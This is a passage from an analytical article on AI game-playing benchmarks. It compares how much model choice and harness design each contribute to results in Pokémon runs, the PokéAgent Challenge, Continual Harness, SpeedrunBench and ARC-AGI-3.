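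Hu also raises the suspicion that Anthropic trained Fable 5 specifically on Pokémon, because a small Qwen model mixed up the first Pokémon of different games while Fable 5 remembered tiny details. But a larger model would normally remember more anyway, and guides to these games are common online. Hu suggests giving Fable 5, GPT, Gemini and several small models the same quiz on obscure facts about FireRed. If all the large models did about equally well, there would be no reason to suspect special training at one company.

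### What an altered map would test

Hu next proposes a version of FireRed with the same graphics and characters but a rearranged map. Viridian City might lie to the west instead of the north. A model that relies on what it sees should do about as well as before, while one that relies on a remembered map should go the wrong way.

A rearranged map could also simply be harder, so the test needs a second model that doesn't remember the original well. Here is an example with invented numbers:

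| Turns to the first badge | Original map | Altered map |
|---|---|---|
| Model that remembers the map | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| Model that doesn't | 5,000 | 5,500 |

The second model took 10% longer on the altered map, which suggests that the map is about 10% harder. On that basis, the first model should have needed 1,980 turns. It needed 2,520 more, which can be attributed to its memory of the original map.

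On the altered map, the first model's memory is wrong, and the model may waste time acting on it. The 2,520 turns therefore reflect both the misleading memory and the loss of a useful guide. If the names and graphics were changed too, the model wouldn't recognise the game, so its memory would be useless but wouldn't mislead it. Comparing the two results would show how quickly a model gives up a false belief, which models in many of the earlier runs were slow to do.

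Moving the towns would not change the order of the story. Fable 5 could still use its knowledge that it had to fetch a parcel for Oak, so testing that kind of knowledge would require changing the errands too. Hu had not posted any results from a rearranged map by 9 September 2026.

### Jev and its list of goals

Jev is made by the company TypeSafe, which calls it a decision model. It is not a language model. A program describes a situation and supplies a list of options, and Jev picks one and gives the odds for its choice. In September 2026 it finished Pokémon Red in 37 hours and 40 minutes, making 16,150 choices for a total of $1.65. Each choice took about eight seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent, while one of Fable 5's turns on FireRed cost about 360 times as much.

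Christian Mathiesen, a developer at the software company Frigade, built the program around Jev. The program read the state of the game, found the routes and kept a list of goals, so Jev only had to choose among the options it was offered. Mathiesen writes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that "JEV only knew where to go next because it had a guide." The line also advertises Frigade, which sells an assistant that guides people through software, but it describes the run accurately. When Jev had to choose the buttons itself, it could not get out of the first town.

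*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) contrasts Jev's success with chatbots that had "stalled for months". The contrast is misleading because the chatbots mostly stalled on finding the way and keeping track of the story, and the program did both for Jev. Besides, Claude, Gemini and GPT models had all finished a Pokémon game by then.

Downing reports that a language model, Claude Opus 5, also coached Jev through its dead ends. If Opus 5 did this by changing the program or the goals, it did what Zhang had done by hand on the first Gemini run. If it told Jev which option to take, it made some of the hardest choices itself. Either way, dead ends are where a player most needs to notice that a plan has failed, and that part of the run is better evidence about Opus 5 than about Jev. The $1.65 probably excludes the cost of Opus 5.

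Setting the two runs side by side shows where each one kept its knowledge of the game:

| | Fable 5 on FireRed | Jev on Red |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the game | screenshots | game state read by the program |
| Finding the way | the model | the program |
| Knowing what to do next | the model's memory from training, and probably its notes | a list of goals in the program |
| Carrying out a decision | the model presses buttons | the model picks an option and the program does the rest |
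| Help at dead ends | none reported | Claude Opus 5 |

Both players had a good idea of the route before they started. But Fable 5 had to recall its plan, recognise where it was and match the two throughout the game, and it could make a mistake at any of these steps. Jev's plan was in a file, so it could not be lost from a summary or recorded wrongly in a note, and Jev could make each choice without remembering the previous one. Long-run coherence came from the program, and Mathiesen and Opus 5 deserve most of the credit for it.

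### What it takes to finish with a plan supplied

The completion proves that the whole system can finish Red cheaply and without a language model making every decision. The failure in the first town proves that Jev needed the program, but no result so far rules out the program finishing without Jev. A conventional program finished the game in 2017 with no model, so a good enough plan can be sufficient on its own.

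A simple way to find out would be to run the same program with random choices in place of Jev's. Suppose it offers four options at each decision, only one of them helps, and a wrong choice just wastes time. A random chooser would need four tries on average to find the right one, while a perfect chooser would need one. Both would finish, so only the number of choices would show which one played better.

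Random moves are less likely to succeed at the end of the game, because the player has to win five battles in a row. If they won each battle 30% of the time, they would win all five only about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002). A player that won each battle 90% of the time would win all five in 59% of attempts. So Jev's decisions could have mattered a great deal there, unless the program had trained the team to such a high level that almost any move would win.

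A poker test gives some reason not to assume that Jev chose well. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) used a similar setup, with a program that did all the arithmetic and gave Jev a list of legal actions. In one hand, Jev held a straight and the program told it that the opponent had a flush, which beats a straight. Jev judged that it was ahead and bet everything it had, five times out of five. The test covered a narrow set of hands, and poker differs from Pokémon, but Jev made a beginner's mistake despite having all the facts it needed and a list of legal actions. In Red, a mistake like that would usually have lost it one battle, and the program would then have sent it back towards the same goal.

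## Experiments that vary model and harness separately

Fable 5 on FireRed and Jev on Red differed in both model and harness, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed. Researchers can separate the two with a grid, running each of a few models in each of a few harnesses several times. Comparing models within one harness shows how much the model matters there, and comparing harnesses for one model shows how much the harness matters for that model. If a harness helps one model and hurts another, the two factors interact, and no single number describes the harness's effect.

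Seth Karten's group at Princeton has run the most useful Pokémon experiments of this kind. Its March 2026 competition paper compares several models in one harness, and its May paper, *Continual Harness*, tests a small set of combinations that vary both model and harness.

### Five models in one harness

The PokéAgent Challenge uses Pokémon Emerald, a 2004 game for the Game Boy Advance. An agent starts in the first town and tries to pass 15 milestones, ending with beating Roxanne, the first gym leader. Karten and colleagues rank agents first by milestones reached, then by time taken. The emulator waits for the model on the main streams, but it keeps running in the challenge. Battles are turn-based, so a slow reply rarely puts the character in danger, but it adds to the agent's time. A fast model can therefore rank above a slower one that makes fewer mistakes.

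In the organisers' own harness, one instance of the model plans the route and calls on others for battles, gym puzzles and getting unstuck. The instance for getting unstuck can also consult map data from the game. Ordinary software finds the shortest path to a chosen place. A separate instance of the model checks whether an objective is complete before the plan moves on, which addresses the kind of mistake that kept Claude in Mt. Moon after it had recorded the cave as cleared.

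The organisers ran five models in this harness. The table compares the fastest and slowest of them with human players.

| | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash (average) | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (range) | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini models and Claude in both time and cost. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions than Gemini 3 Flash but took longer, so their ranking depends on the measure. Pro would have looked like the better player on a stream that froze the emulator between moves and counted actions.

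Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every milestone, so its slow times don't mean that it lost track of the game. Its slowest run took 3.2 times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and game. Viewers of a stream that shows one run per model could easily mistake a difference that large for progress between model generations.

A shared harness can still favour one model. Google provided computing support for the project, and participants in the competition had access to Gemini. If the organisers developed their harness mainly with Gemini, they would have fixed more of Gemini's mistakes than Claude's. Even so, this comparison was much fairer than comparing the 2025 streams.

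### The same models in other harnesses

Karten and colleagues also tried three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. These programs let a model work on software for long periods by reading files, running commands and checking the results. With the same models, they did worse on Emerald than the organisers' harness. The agents often misjudged their progress and lost their place in the sequence of milestones.

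The organisers had connected the coding harnesses to the game so that they could read its state, press buttons and use a pathfinder. But these harnesses relied on the model's context window for memory, and had no separate instance to check objectives or work out why progress had stalled. The comparison suggests that memory and checking mattered a good deal even when finding a route was easy. It can't show which mattered more, because the organisers' harness added both, along with a plan of the route.

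Without a harness, the models completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations.

In an unplanned comparison, a competition team called Deepest reached the badge in 2 hours 4 minutes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 20 minutes faster than the organisers' average with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Deepest had written a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as which first Pokémon to choose against Roxanne, and included pictures of buildings the agent needed to recognise. An older model with better information could evidently keep up with a newer one, though this was a single competition result.

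When the organisers let their own agent search Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse, because it found contradictory advice or applied advice meant for another version of the game. Gemini had also confused versions, from memory, when it searched Pokémon Blue for the Tea, an item found only in the remakes. Deepest's guidebook avoided these problems because people had already chosen the relevant advice.

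The two fastest entries didn't use a language model to choose each move. The winner had a language model write a script for each part of the route, then trained a small network to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The runner-up, which took 1 hour 15 minutes, used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards over many attempts. The fastest entry that left the decisions to a language model took 1 hour 29 minutes, slightly longer than an average person takes.

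### Minimal, expert and self-refining harnesses

*Continual Harness* (Karten et al.) tests whether a model can build a good harness for itself while it plays. Joel Zhang, one of the two lead authors, had previously built a harness for Gemini by hand. The experiments use three kinds of harness.

The minimal harness gives the model a general prompt, a screenshot, a small text map and control of the buttons. The map covers the screen and a narrow margin around it, with a different character for each kind of tile, such as a full stop for open ground and a hash for a wall. The model gets no stored notes, ready-made helpers or list of objectives.

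The expert harness, the hand-built one, includes a pathfinder, a chart of which Pokémon types are strong against which, a damage calculator and a prepared list of objectives.

The self-refining harness starts out the same as the minimal one, but the model can change it during the run. After a fixed number of steps, a second instance of the same model, called the Refiner, reads the recent record of play. It looks for signs of trouble, including walking in circles, failed tool calls and objectives on which the player has made no progress. It then goes through four parts of the harness in turn:

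1. It rewrites the prompt to address the problems it has found.
2. It adds, edits or deletes sub-agents, which are instances of the model with narrower instructions.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills, which are reusable routines and programs, and repairs the ones that have failed.
4. It adds missing facts to the stored memory and corrects old entries.

The game then continues from the same point with the revised harness. If the player keeps walking into a long fence on the way to a town, for example, the Refiner might record where the gap is, write a program that finds a way around obstacles, and tell the player to use it. The self-refining harness can respond to a problem in the same run, even one that only comes up late in the game. Other methods for improving prompts may never reach such a problem, because they restart the task after each revision.

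Karten and colleagues also tested two variants that start with the harness from an earlier successful run. One keeps revising it, and the other leaves it unchanged.

### The Emerald grid

The main grid uses three models from Google's Gemini 3 family. Flash-Lite is the smallest and cheapest, and Pro is the strongest. Each run lasted up to 24 hours. The route extended to the third gym and had 31 milestones instead of 15. The table gives the typical share of milestones reached and the model's cost.

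| | Minimal harness | Self-refining harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3% to 13%, at a similar or higher cost |
| Gemini Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| Gemini Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |

In the right-hand column, Pro's figures are for runs that built the harness from scratch, Flash's are for the variant that inherited a harness and kept revising it, and Flash-Lite's range covers all the variants. Flash's other variants gave much less consistent results.

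In the minimal harness, replacing Flash-Lite with Pro raised completion by 78 percentage points (98 − 20). In the self-refining harness, it raised completion by 87 to 97 points. The effect of changing the harness was much smaller:

- for Pro, 100 − 98 = +2 points
- for Flash, 80 − 77 = +3 points
- for Flash-Lite, between 13 − 20 = −7 and 3 − 20 = −17 points

The difference between the first and last of these effects measures the interaction. The effect of self-refinement was 9 to 19 points higher for Pro than for Flash-Lite. The average of the three effects is close to zero or slightly negative, which misrepresents the effect on both Pro and Flash-Lite.

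Pro's gain looks small partly because it had almost no room to improve. One milestone out of 31 is about 3%, so a typical Pro run in the minimal harness was at most one milestone short of the end. Cost is a better measure of the improvement, and it fell by about 40%. Some of the saving may have come from finishing sooner, since a run can stop using the model once it reaches the last milestone.

Flash's gain of three percentage points is also about one milestone, and its cost rose by 40%. With so few runs and such variable results, the gain is weak evidence of any benefit.

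Flash-Lite's decline is more informative. In the self-refining harness, the same weak model had to play the game, work out why it was playing badly and fix the problem. It might have written poor instructions and programs, or it might have been unable to use good ones. Giving Flash-Lite a harness that Pro had refined would help to separate these explanations. The inherited variants may have come close to this. The paper doesn't identify which model's run supplied their harness, but it was a successful run, and a Flash-Lite run that passed four milestones would hardly count as one. If the harness came from a stronger model, Flash-Lite was unable to make use of a good harness.

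### Where the gains came from

Karten and colleagues also counted button presses, on Emerald up to the second gym and on Red up to the third. This avoids the problem with counting steps, since a reply with three presses counts as three. By this measure, building a harness from scratch closed more than half the gap between the minimal harness and the expert one. The remaining gap was largest in multi-turn battles and inside gyms, where conversations and puzzles matter more than walking.

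Most of the saving came from navigation. At first, the routes that the model's programs found were nearly 50% longer than the shortest ones. The difference soon fell below 10% and stayed there. That figure covers only the best tenth of the navigation programs, so it overstates how well the typical program did. But the model also wrote many programs it never used, and it mostly repaired the ones it relied on.

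Memory contributed less. The harness showed the player the titles of all its stored notes at every step, but in runs that started from scratch, the player rarely reopened them. It consulted notes more often in runs that inherited them, in Mt. Moon on Red and in the third gym on Emerald, but even there it didn't use most of them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model can write a good pathfinder for itself than that it can organize its knowledge.

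The paper's results for inherited harnesses on Red contradict each other. According to the main text, the variant that inherited a harness and kept revising it beat the from-scratch variant at every milestone. According to an appendix, the same variant fell behind from-scratch runs and then behind even the minimal harness. The appendix is more convincing because it also traces the cause. The agents largely stopped using sub-agents, and only about 6% of the few calls they still made went to inherited ones. The rest went to new ones that hadn't been through the same process of repair.

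*Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on a similar self-building harness, tested five harness configurations with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for 24 hours each. Harnesses that the model built were at least as efficient as the expert harness for about the first 80% of the route. Starting with an inherited harness made the early game up to 20% faster, but frozen harnesses did worse as the game got harder. This fits the idea that a harness solves the problems its builder, human or model, has already met.

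### From 0% to 98%

In March, Karten and colleagues reported that models without a harness made effectively no progress on Emerald. In May, Gemini Pro, using a minimal harness, reached 98% of the milestones on a longer list. Several differences between the tests help explain the gap.

The "minimal" harness still included a text map that reliably described every visible tile, so the model could know where the walls were even if it couldn't read them in the picture. The model also had the record of earlier play available when it chose each action. A bare call to a model need not include either. The March paper lists perception and memory among the parts a harness has to supply, so by its standards the minimal setup already included parts of a harness.

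The models had also changed. The earlier paper came out of a competition held in the second half of 2025, while the thesis and much of the later work used Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better model clearly helped, because Flash-Lite got only 20% of the way with the same text map as Pro.

The time rules probably mattered least. In the first test, the game ran while the model was thinking. In the second, each step advanced the game by 120 frames, or about two seconds, and the main measure was the number of button presses. A slow model would have scored badly on time in the first test, but slowness alone doesn't explain why an agent repeats a failed action or never gets out of a conversation.

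Nobody seems to have published a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Emerald without the text map, which would settle how much each difference contributed. Later models can manage without a text map on a similar game. Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did too, on the GPT Plays Pokémon stream. So the finding that a model needs a specialised harness to make any progress described the models tested in 2025 reasonably well, but it no longer held for the strongest models by mid-2026. *Continual Harness* still repeats the finding in its introduction, although the paper's own minimal harness contains no specialised help beyond the map.

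### The harness problem and the capability floor

Karten's team has presented long-horizon play as a problem of the harness more than of model size. *Continual Harness* similarly concludes, in its discussion of sub-agents, that the harness, not the raw model, "carries most of the long-horizon performance". It also describes a "capability floor", a level of ability below which a model can't improve its own harness.

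The two claims are hard to reconcile as general statements. In the Emerald grid, Pro in the minimal harness got further than Flash or Flash-Lite did in any version of the self-refining harness. Here a good harness didn't make up for a weaker model, which one would expect it to do if the harness accounted for most of the performance.

The evidence does support a narrower claim. The harness can determine whether a model finishes the game if the model is strong enough to play but lacks a usable view of the map or a way to keep track of where it is in the game. The models that completed Emerald in the organisers' harness got almost nowhere without one, and the coding harnesses also held them back. Once a model has what it needs to finish, further improvements to the harness mostly save time and money.

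The floor also depends on what the model has to do within the harness. The PokéAgent Challenge had a separate competition for battles against other players, with a harness that searches a few moves ahead and has the model judge the resulting positions. Karten and colleagues measured each model's expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma3-1B, a very small open model, scored 29% without the harness and 53% with it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% without the harness.

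The battle harness therefore closed 24 of the 42 points between the two models, or 57% of the gap. It helped a weak model because people had already written the search, a difficult part of the task, and the model only had to judge positions. The self-refining harness instead gave Flash-Lite more work, because the model had to write and maintain its own tools.

Training is another way past the floor. In a further experiment, Karten and colleagues had the open model Gemma-4 play Red in a harness that kept refining itself. After every 256 steps, one Gemini model scored the play, a stronger one supplied better answers for the worst stretches, and Gemma-4 learned from those corrections. Five runs advanced through the milestones, while untrained Gemma-4 didn't get beyond its first one. Each round began where the last one had ended, so a little of the progress may have come from playing longer.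 The model, the harness and the help from Gemini all affected later play, so the experiment shows that the combination can work but not how much each part contributed.

### With and without a harness on other games

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six games, including the block puzzle Tetris and the crate puzzle Sokoban, with a harness that the researchers could switch on or off. One part of the harness describes the game state in text, such as the coordinates of each box and wall in Sokoban. Another part records recent moves and the lessons the model has drawn from its failures.

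Among models that accept images, 60% of runs beat random play without the harness and 86.7% did with it. The improvement was statistically significant on five of the six games, all but Super Mario Bros.

The harness also made the models easier to compare. Without it, more than three quarters of them often scored zero on Sokoban, the same floor effect that limited the three-model trial in *Research Notes*. But when the harness gives a model the position of every box as text, the model no longer has to find the boxes in a picture, so its score is evidence about planning rather than vision.

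The most useful part of a harness also varies with the game. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compares ten models on four games, with and without support from a harness. Perception support helped most in Sokoban and Tetris, where the layout is hard to read, and memory support helped most in 2048 and Candy Crush. Using both together produced the largest gains. Pokémon requires a lot of both perception and memory, which is one reason its results depend so much on the harness.

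SpeedrunBench (Fujinuma and colleagues, October 2026) ran all its models in the same open-source coding harness, Opencode. Three models reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue by watching the screen and choosing actions. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Kimi K3 got stuck early in the game, around the point where Professor Oak hands over the Pokédex.

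With the harness held constant, the slowest successful model needed three times as many frames as the fastest. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's own runs on Emerald varied by about as much, so one run per model isn't enough for a firm ranking. Once models were strong enough, a general coding harness evidently no longer kept them from reaching a first gym, at least in Blue, although the coding harnesses in the PokéAgent Challenge had failed.

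Another SpeedrunBench experiment changed one feature of the harness and kept the models the same. Over 200 turns, the models edited a slow recording of a level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros., to make it faster. In one version, they submitted a single edit per turn and then saw the result. In the other, they could test up to 200 edits per turn with a scorer before choosing one.

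| Frames to finish the level | One edit per turn | Scorer available | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,228 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 2,009 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 1,930 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,847 | 5.1 |

The scorer made every model's final recording four to five times shorter. It also completely reversed the ranking, so the model that did worst without it did best with it. The reversal could be partly luck, because the models were within about 6% of each other without the scorer. But testing the models only with the scorer, or only without it, would have missed the reversal. The scorer supplied much more trial and error as well as feedback, so its effect did not come from better information alone.

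Fujinuma and colleagues also compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that is less likely to appear heavily in training data. Ten models tried to shorten a recording of each game, and their rankings on the two were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.18. The researchers consider this consistent with memorised knowledge of Pokémon. The evidence for that is weak, because no model improved the Pokémon recording by more than 1%, and rankings based on such small differences would probably not predict much about any game.

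### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it by changing two settings. The games come without instructions, and a model scores higher if it solves them in fewer actions. When the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, the official leaderboard excludes harnesses made specifically for these games, and a separate community leaderboard lists them. The report also predicts that the best general ideas from such harnesses will become part of the models' own services.

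Karten and colleagues tested their self-refining harness on the 25 public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model scored 20.5% at a cost of $774, compared with 8.3% for $5,674 in Hermes, another harness that lets a model save skills. In the self-refining harness, 62% of the actions came from saved programs, while the model in Hermes kept writing similar programs and throwing them away.

The self-refining harness scored higher than Hermes despite completing fewer levels, 64 compared with 70. Hermes used about ten times as many actions per completed level, relative to human players. Some of that difference in actions comes from the stopping rules. The self-refining runs ended once a level took more than five times the human number of actions, whereas Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. The earlier cutoff would have reduced the self-refining harness's cost and average number of actions,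 but it explains less of the difference in score because very slow solutions earn little anyway.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories. ARC Prize published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

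| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by only about three in the adapted one, partly because scores near 100% can't rise much further. Longer thinking probably also helps more in the standard harness because the model loses its reasoning after every action and has to work out the game again each time. In the adapted harness, it can build on its earlier reasoning. The adapted harness also cost less at every level of effort.

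The two figures led to an argument about what OpenAI had achieved. Both the model and the harness contributed to the 99.9%, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits only the harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, well above the 38.3% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had reached in a more helpful setup that preserved its reasoning and summarised its history. The two results come from different sets of games, but the difference probably favoured Sol, whose score in the standard harness was higher on the public set (13.3%) than on the official one (7.8%).

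Both harnesses are reasonable choices. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI complained about the standard setup in July, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI argued that the adapted settings are the ones its customers use and its models were trained with. A buyer choosing a product would reasonably want the score from the adapted settings. For comparing companies, the standard harness has the advantage of giving every model the same interface, although that interface can still handicap one model more than another. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.
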